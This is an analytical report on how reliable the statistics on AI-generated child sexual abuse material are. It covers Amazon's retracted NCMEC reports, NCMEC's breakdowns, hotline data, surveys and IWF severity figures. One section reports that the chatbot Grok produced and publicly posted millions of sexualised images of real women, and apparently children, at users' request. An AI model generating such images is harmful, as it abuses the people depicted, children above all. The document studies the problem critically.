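Amazon (2026) gave the results of a human review of the 1,098,047 reports in a letter of 22 April 2026 to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. It confirmed 4,376 reports as CSAM, or one in 251, and retracted the other 1,093,671. Only Amazon could do this review, because the reports had reached NCMEC without the files.

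According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, none of Amazon's 1.1 million reports contained information police could act on, such as a suspect or a location. In a statement to the technology site Engadget, quoted in *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said it had told NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable because the data came from third parties. It had used a separate account to keep these reports from diluting its others.

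That explanation turned out to be only partly right. In January 2026 Amazon still said it didn't have the data for an actionable report, but by April it had found web addresses for at least some of the confirmed images and passed them to NCMEC, which can ask a website's host to take an image down. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon now has people check matches before it reports them, and its reports include the web address, the file name and the file itself.

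The published totals still include the reports Amazon retracted. NCMEC published its 2025 figures in May 2026, a month after Amazon's letter. They show 21.3 million reports, 1.5 million of them linked to AI. Without the retracted reports, the totals would be about 20.2 million and 400,000, and the AI share would drop from 7% to 2%.

### How the press and the Senate read the number

The half-year figure first appeared in a July 2025 New York Times article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025). According to the reprint, NCMEC had received "485,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM", and Amazon had reported 380,000 incidents of it. A reader would naturally conclude that people were using Amazon's AI products to make abuse images on a vast scale.

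The Times ran a correction the next day, saying that the reports covered attempts to create material as well as AI-generated material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that this was still wrong, since most of the reports came from vetting training data and involved neither. The Star's reprint kept the original wording.

Lawmakers soon cited the number. On 22 July 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill to encourage AI developers to screen their training data for known CSAM. The press release from Cornyn's office, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), cited NCMEC for the statement that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate", with nearly half a million incidents in six months. Most of those incidents came from the kind of screening the bill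 was meant to encourage, so the number would have gone up if the bill had passed and worked.

NCMEC's September article described the rise as one of several "alarming increases" and did not break it down. John Shehan, a senior vice president, said that the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm". He was wrong about more than four-fifths of the AI reports, though nobody outside Amazon could have known the extent of the error.

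Bloomberg found the explanation in January 2026, in an investigation that The Star reprinted as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. An Amazon spokesperson said that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. About 99.97% of them came from scans of "non-proprietary training data", and the loose threshold produced "a high percentage of false positives". A match with a known file doesn't prove that the file is a photograph, because hash lists can include AI-generated images found earlier, but with only 4,376 confirmed files this makes little difference.

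Within nine months, the description of the same reports changed from AI-generated abuse images to copies of old abuse photographs, and then to files that were almost all harmless. The January correction still overstated how much of the material was CSAM. In a letter written the day the Bloomberg story came out, Pfefferkorn treated all 380,000 half-year reports as known CSAM. An update the following day added that many might not be CSAM at all.

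### Whose fault was it?

Pfefferkorn blames both organisations. The letter's main complaint is about the form. NCMEC had known since at least February 2025 that the checkbox meant different things to different companies, yet it released the totals without saying so. At least 78% of the AI reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated material, and for six months the public, researchers and Congress believed otherwise. The mistake could have affected policy, NCMEC's funding needs and Amazon's reputation, since people choosing an AI product might have thought Amazon's products were unusually dangerous.

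NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a multi-year rebuild of its reporting system, partly to allow "more granular and clearer reporting". It added that a better form would help only if companies filled it in, and that Amazon chose not to give detail. NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before.

Both arguments have some merit. More checkboxes would have let Amazon mark its reports as training data, which would have prevented the worst misreading even if every other field had stayed blank. But they would not have exposed the false matches, because Amazon had not yet reviewed the files. Even without a new form, NCMEC could have added a sentence of caution in September, when one account with "AI Services" in its name was responsible for most of the total.

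It is unclear why Amazon and NCMEC did not resolve this privately. Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board. Amazon says NCMEC had known since 2024 that the reports would contain little detail. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that NCMEC had been "really clear" with Amazon that the reports were unusable.

### What were the other 400,000 reports?

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published on 31 March, was the first public breakdown of the 2025 figure.

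| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 | Does it involve new AI-generated imagery? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's matches in training data | 1.1 million | No, according to Amazon |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | 12,000 | Usually not |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | Yes |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 | Only if the attempt worked |
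| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file, without text prompts | 145,000 | Sometimes |
| Other uses, such as abusive chats | 3,000 | Usually not |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 | Unknown |
| **Sum of the parts** | **About 1.43 million** | |
| **NCMEC's total** | **More than 1.5 million** | |

The parts fall about 70,000 short of the total. Rounding can't explain the gap, since NCMEC gives most of the parts to the nearest thousand. The missing reports are probably also ones in which AI's role was unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) covers a later index of the same data by Childlight, a child-safety research institute, and notes that NCMEC could not determine AI's role in more than 200,000 reports. Adding the missing 70,000 to the 133,000 reports already listed as unclear gives about 203,000. If this explanation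 is right, NCMEC doesn't know what role AI played in half of the reports that did not come from Amazon.

The category of 145,000 is the largest with a stated use, but its description is hard to interpret. In March, NCMEC described users who "alter or manipulate" CSAM files, but on its page about generative AI, it describes users who "engage or alter" a file. Altering a picture of abuse produces a new one, but engaging with it might only mean uploading an old file to an AI service, which creates nothing new. The phrase "without text prompts" is also ambiguous. The users may have typed nothing, or the companies may have left out what they typed. The second reading is plausible for at least some reports, because X.AI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025 and has since started to include image-generation prompts.

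The ambiguity also affects NCMEC's figure of 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. That figure is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000, so the ambiguous category makes up about four-fifths of it.

Other companies also scan their training data. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found possible CSAM this way and reported it. Anthropic said it had reported none, and Meta did not say whether it had found any. Meta and Google also said they try to distinguish their AI-related reports from the rest. Companies other than Amazon filed 12,000 such reports in 2025. That is about 1% of Amazon's number, but nearly three times the number Amazon eventually confirmed. NCMEC has not published how many of the 12,000 turned out to be CSAM.

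Part of the growth outside Amazon comes from companies that had only recently begun to file many reports. OpenAI and X.AI filed at least 210,000 reports in 2025, which is more than half of the 400,000 from outside Amazon if NCMEC counted them all as AI-related. Amazon and OpenAI accounted for all but about 30,000 of the AI-related reports in the first half of the year, so most of X.AI's reports were either filed later or not yet labeled AI-related. X.AI also resubmitted earlier reports with more information about users, and if NCMEC counted those again, some of the increase comes from duplicates.

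Childlight compares 400,000 reports with the 4,700 of 2023, an increase of more than 8,400%. This is a better comparison than 1.5 million against 67,000 because it leaves out Amazon. But Childlight cautions that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated material. IBTimes UK's headline, *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026), omits that caution and adds "With Children Targeted Through Fake Images".

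### Is the real volume "really, really small"?

After the Bloomberg story, some commentators went to the opposite extreme. McNulty had said that, apart from Amazon's, the AI-related reports of 2025 came in "really, really small volumes". Pfefferkorn took this as good news and concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". Techdirt used the same quotation.

The breakdown NCMEC published two months later does not fit that remark. Reports from everyone but Amazon came to about 400,000, six times the 2024 total including Amazon. They also seem to have accelerated, from about 105,000 in the first half of 2025 to nearly 300,000 in the second. McNulty may have been talking only about training data, since NCMEC had also told Bloomberg that other companies' reports of that kind amounted to "a handful". Even so, there were 12,000 of those reports, far more than "a handful" suggests.

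The share of reports that involve AI-generated material depends on which reports are counted. The 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM are about 0.03% of the 21.3 million reports of 2025. The 182,000 are 0.9%, and the full 400,000 are about 2%. Pfefferkorn was right that AI-generated material is a small part of what NCMEC receives and that the true number is a fraction of what Congress had been told. But the absolute number may not be small. Between 7,000 and almost 390,000 reports could involve AI-generated imagery, because nobody can tell what is in the unclear ones.

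The files that NCMEC staff have looked at are better evidence. From January 2023 to December 2025, they classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. That is about ten times as many as the IWF identified in 2024 and 2025, though the two organisations apply different laws and NCMEC receives far more material. Even if all 158,000 had arrived in 2025, they would have made up only 0.7% of the 21.2 million distinct images and videos that companies sent NCMEC that year.

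The count of 158,000 files shows that NCMEC receives more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material. The count is probably too low, because staff do not view every file and may mistake a realistic AI image for a photograph. It doesn't show how fast the amount is growing, because NCMEC gives a single total for three years.

### Why companies flagged so few files

Over the same three years, providers marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated, about one for every 14 that NCMEC staff identified. Providers had been able to flag individual files since October 2023, when NCMEC added the option to the form.

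This probably doesn't contradict the Amazon case, in which the company wrongly applied the AI label more than a million times. Amazon's reports contained no files, so there was nothing to flag. Together, the figures suggest that companies put the label on too many reports and too few images.

NCMEC presents the gap as a failing by the companies. Police need to know whether a picture shows a child who may be in danger now, and if the company hasn't said the picture is AI-generated, NCMEC's staff have to work it out. But a company has little reason to spend time finding out, since the law does not require it to say how an image was made.

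Some companies may also leave the box unticked because they can't tell that an image is AI-generated, although the companies Pfefferkorn and Grossman interviewed were generally confident that they could detect AI-generated CSAM. Either that confidence is misplaced or many companies recognise the images and don't tick the box. The proposed STOP CSAM Act addresses only the second problem. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* describes a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000 for a platform that knowingly leaves out the information when it is "reasonably available". The penalty presumably wouldn't apply to a company that never checks whether an image is AI-generated.

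### What is known about 2026

NCMEC published half-year figures in 2025 but has not done so again. The newest figures on its data platform, *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, are for the full year 2025, and NCMEC added them in May 2026.

Figures are available for one state, Georgia. Senator Ossoff's office asked NCMEC in June 2026 for data on AI and children there, and Shehan presented some of it at a press conference the next month. According to *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI* (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026), NCMEC made 14 reports of AI-generated CSAM available to Georgia's state investigators in 2023, 105 in 2024, 202 in 2025 and 448 in the first three months of 2026. The senator's office calls this a 3,100% increase, but that compares one quarter with a full year. The monthly average has risen about 128-fold since 2023.

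Georgia's count less than doubled in 2025, while the national total grew 22-fold. NCMEC could not assign Amazon's reports to any state because they had no location, so they barely affected Georgia's count. But the count also left out real cases whenever a company did not report its user's location.

That makes it harder to interpret Georgia's jump in early 2026, to about nine times the previous year's quarterly average. More than 90% of X.AI's reports had originally given police too little to act on, but NCMEC noticed significantly better reporting from the company in the first months of 2026. Reports that once would have lacked an address could now reach Georgia, which would raise the state's count even if people's use of AI had not changed.

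Better addresses do not seem to be the whole explanation. X.AI told Grassley that it had submitted more than 127,000 reports so far in 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. The committee released the replies in June, so X.AI had nearly matched its 2025 total in less than six months, although some of those reports could be resubmissions.

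## How much do the reports miss?

The reports probably miss a great deal, but nobody can say exactly how much. NCMEC lists more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM since 2023. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimates from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) in one year. The two figures cover different places and different kinds of evidence, but those differences alone could hardly explain such a large gap. Reports also include duplicates and false alarms, which inflate the count, so nobody can get the true total by multiplying the number of reports by some factor.

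### What never reaches a report

A provider can report only what passes through its own service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model (an AI model whose files anyone can copy and run) can make images on a home computer without any company seeing the request or the result. Hotlines won't find the images unless that person posts them. Otherwise, they are discovered only if the police seize the computer.

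With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so the company that carries it can't scan it on its servers. The company can still act on a user's complaint. The IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* recommends "upload prevention", which checks a file before encryption. Privacy advocates dislike the idea, and a group of cryptographers and security researchers argued in 2021 that scanning on people's devices amounts to bulk interception, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Upload prevention would also do little about new AI-generated images, because it looks for known files.

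Some material is on the open web but behind a paywall. Analysts at Ireland's Hotline.ie could tell that there was illegal content behind paywalls but could not open it under their current procedures, according to the Irish Examiner's *Reports of computer-generated child sexual abuse material rose 325% last year* (2026).

Some AI-generated files also pass as photographs, and this may have happened with still images in 2025. In July 2025, IWF experts described AI-generated videos as "indistinguishable" from genuine imagery, in a statement reprinted as EU Reporter's *Child sexual abuse* (2025). The effect on the AI count could be large. The IWF recorded about 445,000 criminal still images in 2025 that it did not label as AI-generated. If just 1% of those were unrecognised AI images, the true number of AI images would be about 9,000 instead of the recorded 4,586.

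Many victims also never tell anyone, and some don't know the pictures exist. A boy who fakes a nude photograph of a classmate may show it only to friends, on his phone. Unless someone reports it to a company, a hotline or the police, it won't appear in the statistics.

### What gets counted twice or by mistake

Amazon's million false matches are the extreme case of overcounting, but many ordinary reports are doubtful too. Drawing on official replies, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that Germany's federal police office, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), receives more than 500 tips a day from NCMEC, and that only a little over half are relevant under criminal law. Meister calls the rest false reports, which is probably too harsh, because a report can describe something real that breaks American law or a company's rules without being a crime in Germany.

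In an older dispute, the Swiss federal police and NCMEC assessed the same reports very differently. A police spokesperson said that just under 10% of the roughly 9,000 reports they had received in a year were criminally relevant. NCMEC's analysts then reviewed the images and videos in every report they had made available to Switzerland in 2020. NCMEC (2022) estimates that at least 63% of the reports with imagery contained graphic CSAM, even under a deliberately narrow definition. Part of the difference arises because the Swiss figure covered all reports and NCMEC's covered only those with imagery. The rest is hard to explain, and NCMEC says the Swiss police did not reply when it asked.

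Duplicates are common when hotlines pass reports to each other. Members of INHOPE, the international association of hotlines, send reports to the country where the material is hosted. INHOPE's *Annual Report* counts 4,781,125 suspected records exchanged this way in 2025, up from 1,055,210 in 2024. (INHOPE describes this as an increase of more than 450%, but the 2025 figure is about 4.5 times the 2024 figure, which is an increase of about 353%.) Members increasingly receive reports from other hotlines as well as from the public, so one webpage can appear in the statistics of two countries.

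### What other hotlines found

The hotlines co-funded by the European Union received 4,546,694 reports of potentially illegal content in 2025, of which 2,551,833 concerned child sexual abuse or exploitation material, according to Better Internet for Kids, the EU programme that collects their data. Trindade Pereira (2026) introduced these figures in Euronews by saying that online child exploitation is increasing across Europe. That may well be true, but a count of reports can't establish it.

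Better Internet for Kids gives a figure of 345,812 reports for the first quarter of 2026, from 28 hotlines in 26 countries. The quarterly average for 2025 was about 638,000, counting only reports about child sexual abuse. Unless the two datasets cover different hotlines, reports fell by almost half, but that is not enough to conclude that abuse fell too.

AI-generated material is harder to trace in these statistics because hotlines define it in different ways. INHOPE's *Hotlines Report Sharp Increase in Synthetic and AI-Generated Imagery* (2026) describes a marked rise in 2025, when some members saw 2,000% more "virtual" content than in 2023. Much of that content was animated or computer-generated, and INHOPE notes that not all such material is illegal.

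Ireland's figures show how much the definition matters. Hotline.ie found 1,544 computer-generated depictions of child sexual abuse in 2025, 325% more than the year before, which implies about 363 in 2024. The 2025 count is three times the IWF's 491 reports of AI-generated imagery, though Ireland is much smaller than the UK. The Irish category probably includes cartoons and other computer graphics, which the IWF counts separately. Hotline.ie also counts "instances", which may not be the same unit as IWF reports. The public used the hotline far more too, making 8,605 reports, up from 5,346.

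### Counting everything in one place

Researchers can avoid depending on reports by counting everything posted on one site. The IWF did this for its October 2023 study of a dark-web forum, where users posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Analysts set aside those that showed no children or were clearly legal and examined the remaining 11,108. They judged 2,562 to be realistic criminal images and another 416 to be prohibited images.

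The method gives a firm number for a defined place and period. It also showed how much the hotline's routine work was missing at the time. The hotline's routine count for 2023 was only 51 webpages, including those with prohibited images. In one month, that one forum had more than half as many realistic criminal images as the IWF identified in all of 2025.

But the IWF chose the forum because people shared abuse material there, so its numbers can't be scaled up to the rest of the internet. The month may not have been typical either. The 20,000 figure is also easy to misquote as the number of abuse images, which would overstate the IWF's finding almost sevenfold.

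### Sampling a mainstream platform

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women and children, for example to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, which gave outsiders a rare chance to measure what people were making with a mainstream AI product.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It sorted the sample with the help of AI and estimated that about 3 million of all the images were sexualised, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that CCDH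 classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised and applied that share to the full set.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in The New York Times, separately estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or 41% of what it posted. Much of the gap between this estimate and CCDH's arises because CCDH also counted images of men and children and covered two more days.

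The estimate for children is much less certain than the one for sexualised images overall. The estimate of 23,000 is 0.5% of the 4.6 million images, so it rests on about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true figure between roughly 18,000 and 28,000. Sorting mistakes could matter more. If CCDH wrongly put one in 400 of the sampled images into this category, those would make up 50 of the 100. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, especially for older teenagers, and errors could go either way.

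AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a higher share for young people, but for a different category. The European research group analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. An AI model judged the ages, 18-year-olds are legally adults, and the 2% isn't limited to sexualised images. Applying it to all 4.6 million images would give an estimate of about 92,000 that showed young people in any context, sexualised or not.

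"Sexualised" is also a broader term than CSAM. A picture of a child in a bikini may be degrading and made without consent but not meet the legal definition. Nobody has published how many of the 23,000 images a British analyst would have judged criminal. If one in five were criminal, Grok posted as many criminal images of children in 11 days as the IWF counted AI-generated still images in all of 2025.

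The sample also covers only what Grok posted publicly on X, so it excludes images that users made privately, with Grok or with other tools. Researchers also need access to the platform to make such estimates. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh complains that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into AI-generated sexual images there. If a company restricts access, researchers may be unable to repeat this kind of estimate and tell whether the company's safeguards have worked.

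### Asking young people

Surveys can pick up fakes that never left a classmate's phone. The largest recent one is a household survey by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL. It covered about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 parents or carers in each of 11 countries. In some countries, 1 child in 25 said that someone had turned their image into a sexually explicit deepfake in the past year.

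UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) states that at least 1.2 million children "disclosed" this. That number is an estimate, because the researchers interviewed only about 11,000 children. They applied the percentage in each country to the number of children that age who use the internet. If 1 in 25 was the highest national rate, at most about 440 children can have told an interviewer that it had happened to them.

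The national samples were designed to represent almost the whole population of each country, so they are much better evidence than a poll of volunteers. But in a sample of 1,000 children, 1 in 25 is about 40 children. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 5%, and if ten of those 40 had misunderstood the question, the number of cases would fall by a quarter.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. Children can't report a fake they have never seen, and some will not admit to one in an interview at home. The survey also leaves out everyone under 12, although the IWF most often judges the children in AI-generated images to be between 7 and 10. However, many of those younger children may be invented, in which case no survey could reach them.

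The non-profit Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States for a study it published in 2025. About one teenager in 17 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and about one in eight knew somebody it had happened to. The higher figure is a poor guide to the number of victims. If one girl in a school year of 100 is targeted and everybody hears about it, all 99 of her classmates know a victim.

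The methods count different things, so their results can't be added together or converted into one another.

| Method | Design and sample | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of one forum (2023) | All 20,254 AI-generated images posted in a month; analysts examined 11,108 | 2,562 realistic criminal images and 416 prohibited ones | One site, chosen because people shared abuse material there |
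| Sample from a platform (2025–26) | 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted on X in 11 days | About 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children | Rests on about 100 images, not all of them necessarily illegal |
| Household surveys (published 2026) | About 1,000 internet users aged 12–17 in each of 11 countries | At least 1.2 million children in a year | Few positive answers per country; children may not know or say |
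| US survey (published 2025) | 1,200 people aged 13–20 | About 1 teenager in 17 | Small sample and self-reported |

Surveys are the best of these for estimating how many children are affected. They are also the only ones that could in principle track that number over time without the results depending on how hard anyone searches for the material, but they would have to ask the same questions in the same countries every year or two.

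### How a count can double when nothing else changes

Suppose people upload 10,000 illegal files a year to a service. In the first year, the company scans 20% of all uploads, and its software recognises half the illegal files it scans. The company sends one report for each file recognised. The next year, it buys more computing power and scans 40%. In the third year, it encrypts most of its service and can scan only 10%, while the number of illegal files grows by half.

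| Year | Illegal files uploaded | Share of uploads scanned | Share of those recognised | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 40% | 50% | 2,000 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 10% | 50% | 750 |

Reports double in the second year although users behave the same way. Reports then fall by more than 60% in the year the problem gets worse. Someone who knew the scanning rates could work out the true numbers, but companies rarely publish those rates.

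### When Europe's scanning rule lapsed

The European Union went through something close to the third year of this example in 2020 and 2021. In December 2020, EU law protecting the confidentiality of messages began to cover online messaging services, with no exception for companies that scanned for CSAM. Reports to NCMEC concerning the EU fell by 46% in the first three weeks and by 58% over 18 weeks. In 2021, NCMEC made 555,831 reports available to EU countries, down from 1,046,350 in 2020, while its worldwide total rose by 35%. Abuse is very unlikely to have halved in Europe while it grew everywhere else.

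The law's effect depended on how each company responded. Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo promised to keep scanning. Facebook, by far the largest source of CyberTipline reports at the time, was not among them. The EU passed a temporary exemption that took effect in August 2021, but reports stayed low for the rest of the year, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly*.

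The EU extended the exemption in 2024, but it expired on 3 April 2026. A week earlier, the European Parliament had rejected a further extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) explains that Parliament had wanted a shorter, narrower extension but could not agree on one with the member states.

The BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports. By late June, its figures showed only a slight dip, within the usual fluctuations, and it could not link the dip to the end of the exemption. Reports probably held up because the biggest companies kept scanning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat had announced the day after the expiry that they would continue, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*. Meta owns Facebook, the company whose absence mattered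 most in 2020.

The German figures don't prove that the lapse was harmless, because they cover one country and less than three months, and smaller companies may have stopped scanning without a visible effect on the total. But they contradict some political claims. The EPP Group, the main centre-right group in the European Parliament, said that platforms had been "legally barred" from flagging CSAM and that as many as 55,000 reports a day had gone missing. The IWF, which campaigned for the exemption, acknowledges that the law did not explicitly prohibit detection without the exemption. And 55,000 reports a day would be about 20 million a year, close to what the CyberTipline receives worldwide. In 2020, before the first gap, there were fewer than 3,000 reports a day concerning the EU.

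The exemption came back into force on 31 July 2026, after Parliament approved a new version on 9 July and the member states adopted it on 23 July. It lasts until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, although the member states said this did not settle their position on a permanent law, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

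Negotiations on the permanent law were continuing at the start of December 2026, with the next round due on the 8th. Negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted messages from that law too, but they still disagree about what companies may look for in unencrypted ones. At least nine governments want to allow searches for known material, new material and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Parliament wants to allow only searches for known material that are aimed at specific users and approved in advance.

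The difference between known and new material matters a great deal for AI-generated CSAM, because hash matching can't find a newly made image. If Parliament's position becomes law, companies could no longer look for new images in Europeans' messages, and reports of such images would probably fall even if people were making more.

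## How has the material changed, and which children does it harm?

AI-generated CSAM has shifted from still images towards realistic video, some of it with sound. The IWF puts a larger share of it in the most severe legal category than of other abuse material, although the gap is less clear than the headline percentages suggest. Nearly all the children in the still images are girls, and the most common apparent age is 7 to 10. Blackmail with sexual images mostly affects teenage boys, and nobody has counted how often it involves AI.

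### From still images to video with sound

The first AI-generated abuse videos that IWF analysts saw, in early 2024, were altered versions of existing footage. An IWF analyst recalls that the first fully synthetic one was more like a choppy series of photographs than a film. According to the IWF, the material went from short clips to longer videos with several scenes during 2025, and the more recent videos had AI-generated sound, including children's voices.

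The evidence for these changes varies in quality. The IWF's file counts show the move to video. They also give some support to the claim about realism, because only one AI-generated video in 2025 fell into the "prohibited" class. The realistic share of images and videos combined rose from 92% in 2024 to 99% in 2025, though these figures depend partly on which sites analysts visited.

The only evidence about sound is what analysts happened to notice. Assessors usually watch abuse videos with the sound off because the material is so distressing, according to the IWF's *Analysis of Video Severity*. AI-generated voices could therefore be more common than the analysts' remarks suggest.

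According to the IWF, AI-generated images can now look so much like ordinary photographs that analysts often recognise them as synthetic only because they know the victim. If so, analysts are more likely to mistake AI-generated images of unfamiliar or invented children for photographs, and known victims would be overrepresented in the material the IWF labels as AI-generated.

Realistic AI-generated material can also hurt children whose abuse was filmed. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that genuine footage of abuse was AI-generated and shows no real child. The IWF gives no figure for how often defendants try this or how often it works.

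### How severe is it?

In 2025 the IWF's assessors put 65% of AI-generated videos in Category A, the most severe grade, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. The gap for still images was smaller, and AI-generated stills were also more common in Category C, the least severe.

| Criminal material assessed in 2025 | Category A | Category B | Category C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated videos | 65% | 30% | 5% |
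| Other videos | 43% | – | – |
| AI-generated still images | 23% | 13% | 64% |
| Other still images | 15% | 35% | 50% |

The 5%, 13% and 35% figures are each the remainder after subtracting the other two grades' shares from 100%. The 30% figure comes from the IWF's January statement, when its total was three videos lower.

Another IWF page instead compares the 65% for AI-generated videos with 46% for "non-AI images", and gives Category A shares of 33% for AI-generated images and 23% for "non-AI videos". The IWF seems to have swapped "images" and "videos" for the non-AI material. The page also covers 2024 and 2025 together, so its percentages differ from those for 2025 alone.

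Growth figures from the IWF make it possible to check this. The number of criminal videos of all kinds rose by 50% in 2025, to 63,682, and the number in Category A rose by 29%. Working backwards, about 51% of the videos assessed in 2024 were Category A. The share for non-AI videos over the two years then comes to 46% or 47%, so the 46% must belong to videos. (The IWF describes the 29% as a proportion of the previous year's total for all categories. That can't be right, because its rises of 29%, 14% and 214% for the three categories would then add up to 257%, not 50%.)

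The 33% for AI-generated still images also makes sense as a two-year figure. If the share was 23% in 2025, it must have been about 40% in 2024, which matches The Decoder's report that Category A made up nearly 40% of AI-generated material that year.

AI-generated still images became less severe on average in 2025. The share in Category A fell from about 40% to 23%, and the share in Category C rose from about 36% to 64%. But much of the most severe material was now video. For stills and videos together, about 41% of AI-generated files were Category A in 2025, hardly more than the year before. The number of Category A files rose by just under a fifth, from about 2,800 to about 3,300.

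The IWF's phrase "increasingly extreme" is only partly right. AI-generated material is more severe than other material of the same format, but the overall share in Category A, the most severe category, barely changed between 2024 and 2025. However, a count of files understates the significance of Category A material shifting from still images to videos, because a video can show much more.

### Severity fell during 2025

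The annual figure of 65% also conceals a fall within the year.

| Period | AI-generated videos | In Category A | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| January–June 2025 | 1,286 | 1,006 | 78% |
| July–December 2025 | 2,157 | 1,227 | 57% |

The Category A figure for the second half of 2025 is the year's 2,233 minus the first half's 1,006, which assumes that the IWF did not regrade any of the earlier videos. The figure of four videos for 2024 comes from the IWF's statement that Category A videos increased more than 550-fold, since 2,233 is 558 times four. The IWF's reported increases for Categories B and C imply eight videos and one video respectively, which gives the correct total of 13.

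In July 2025, when Category A accounted for 78% of the videos, the Internet Watch Foundation reported its analysts' warning that AI-generated abuse material was becoming more extreme as the tools improved. That share then fell by 21 percentage points because the number of Category A videos grew by 22%, while the number in Categories B and C more than tripled, from 280 to 930. Perhaps a wider range of people had begun making videos. Analysts may also have found a few large collections of less severe videos, and a few hundred files would be enough to shift the percentage.

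The comparison with other videos has a similar weakness. Their Category A share fell in 2025, largely because the number of Category C videos more than tripled. The IWF thinks some of the growth in its video figures may come from reviewing more video, and it notes that the total depends partly on which police datasets its staff are working through. The Category A share of AI-generated videos from the second half of 2025 was 14 points above that year's 43%, but only about 6 points above the 51% for all videos in 2024. AI-generated videos are probably more severe than others, but the size of the difference depends on which ordinary videos they are compared with.

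### Who appears in the images?

Girls made up 97% of the children in the AI-generated still images that the IWF assessed in 2025, down from 98% in 2024. The Decoder gives a figure of 97% for abuse material of all kinds, so the imbalance is not specific to AI.

The most common age group in AI-generated still images was 7 to 10, at 44%, compared with 11 to 13 in other still images. The IWF tentatively suggests that some image generators may produce younger children more easily because the physical signs of early puberty are hard to imitate. If so, the ages reflect the software's limits as well as what offenders want. However, IWF analysts see people requesting and making images of children of all ages.

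These percentages count images rather than children, and the IWF cautions that one child may appear many times. Excluding grids, 44% of the year's still images is about 1,900, so a single set of 200 pictures of one girl would make up about a tenth of that age group. When the child is invented, "age" means only how old the figure looks to an assessor.

Children who appeared to be 3 to 6 were the fastest-growing age group, up 31% since 2024. If the IWF is counting images, the group's share roughly doubled, because the total number of AI-generated stills fell by about a third. The IWF's October 2026 announcement about the first half of 2026 also mentions images of children under two. The same caution about large sets applies to both age groups.

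Assessors record only severity for videos and grids, so the IWF has no data on sex or age for 45% of the AI-generated files from 2025, including about two-thirds of those in Category A. The finding that 97% of the children are girls therefore covers the less severe material much better than the most severe.

### Known victims

The IWF reports that when offenders put known victims into new videos, the abuse shown is often worse than in the original imagery. Some creators also share AI models of a particular victim so others can make their own videos of that child. NCMEC also reports that offenders are manipulating old CSAM to make new abusive content.

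The IWF found subscription platforms that sold access to several models of children, some of them clearly based on known victims.

All of this comes from what analysts recognised, and neither organisation gives a number of victims or a share of files. Analysts who see the same children's faces for years are well placed to recognise them, so their observations are strong evidence that the practice exists. They are weak evidence of how common it is, because analysts often identify an image as AI-generated by recognising the victim.

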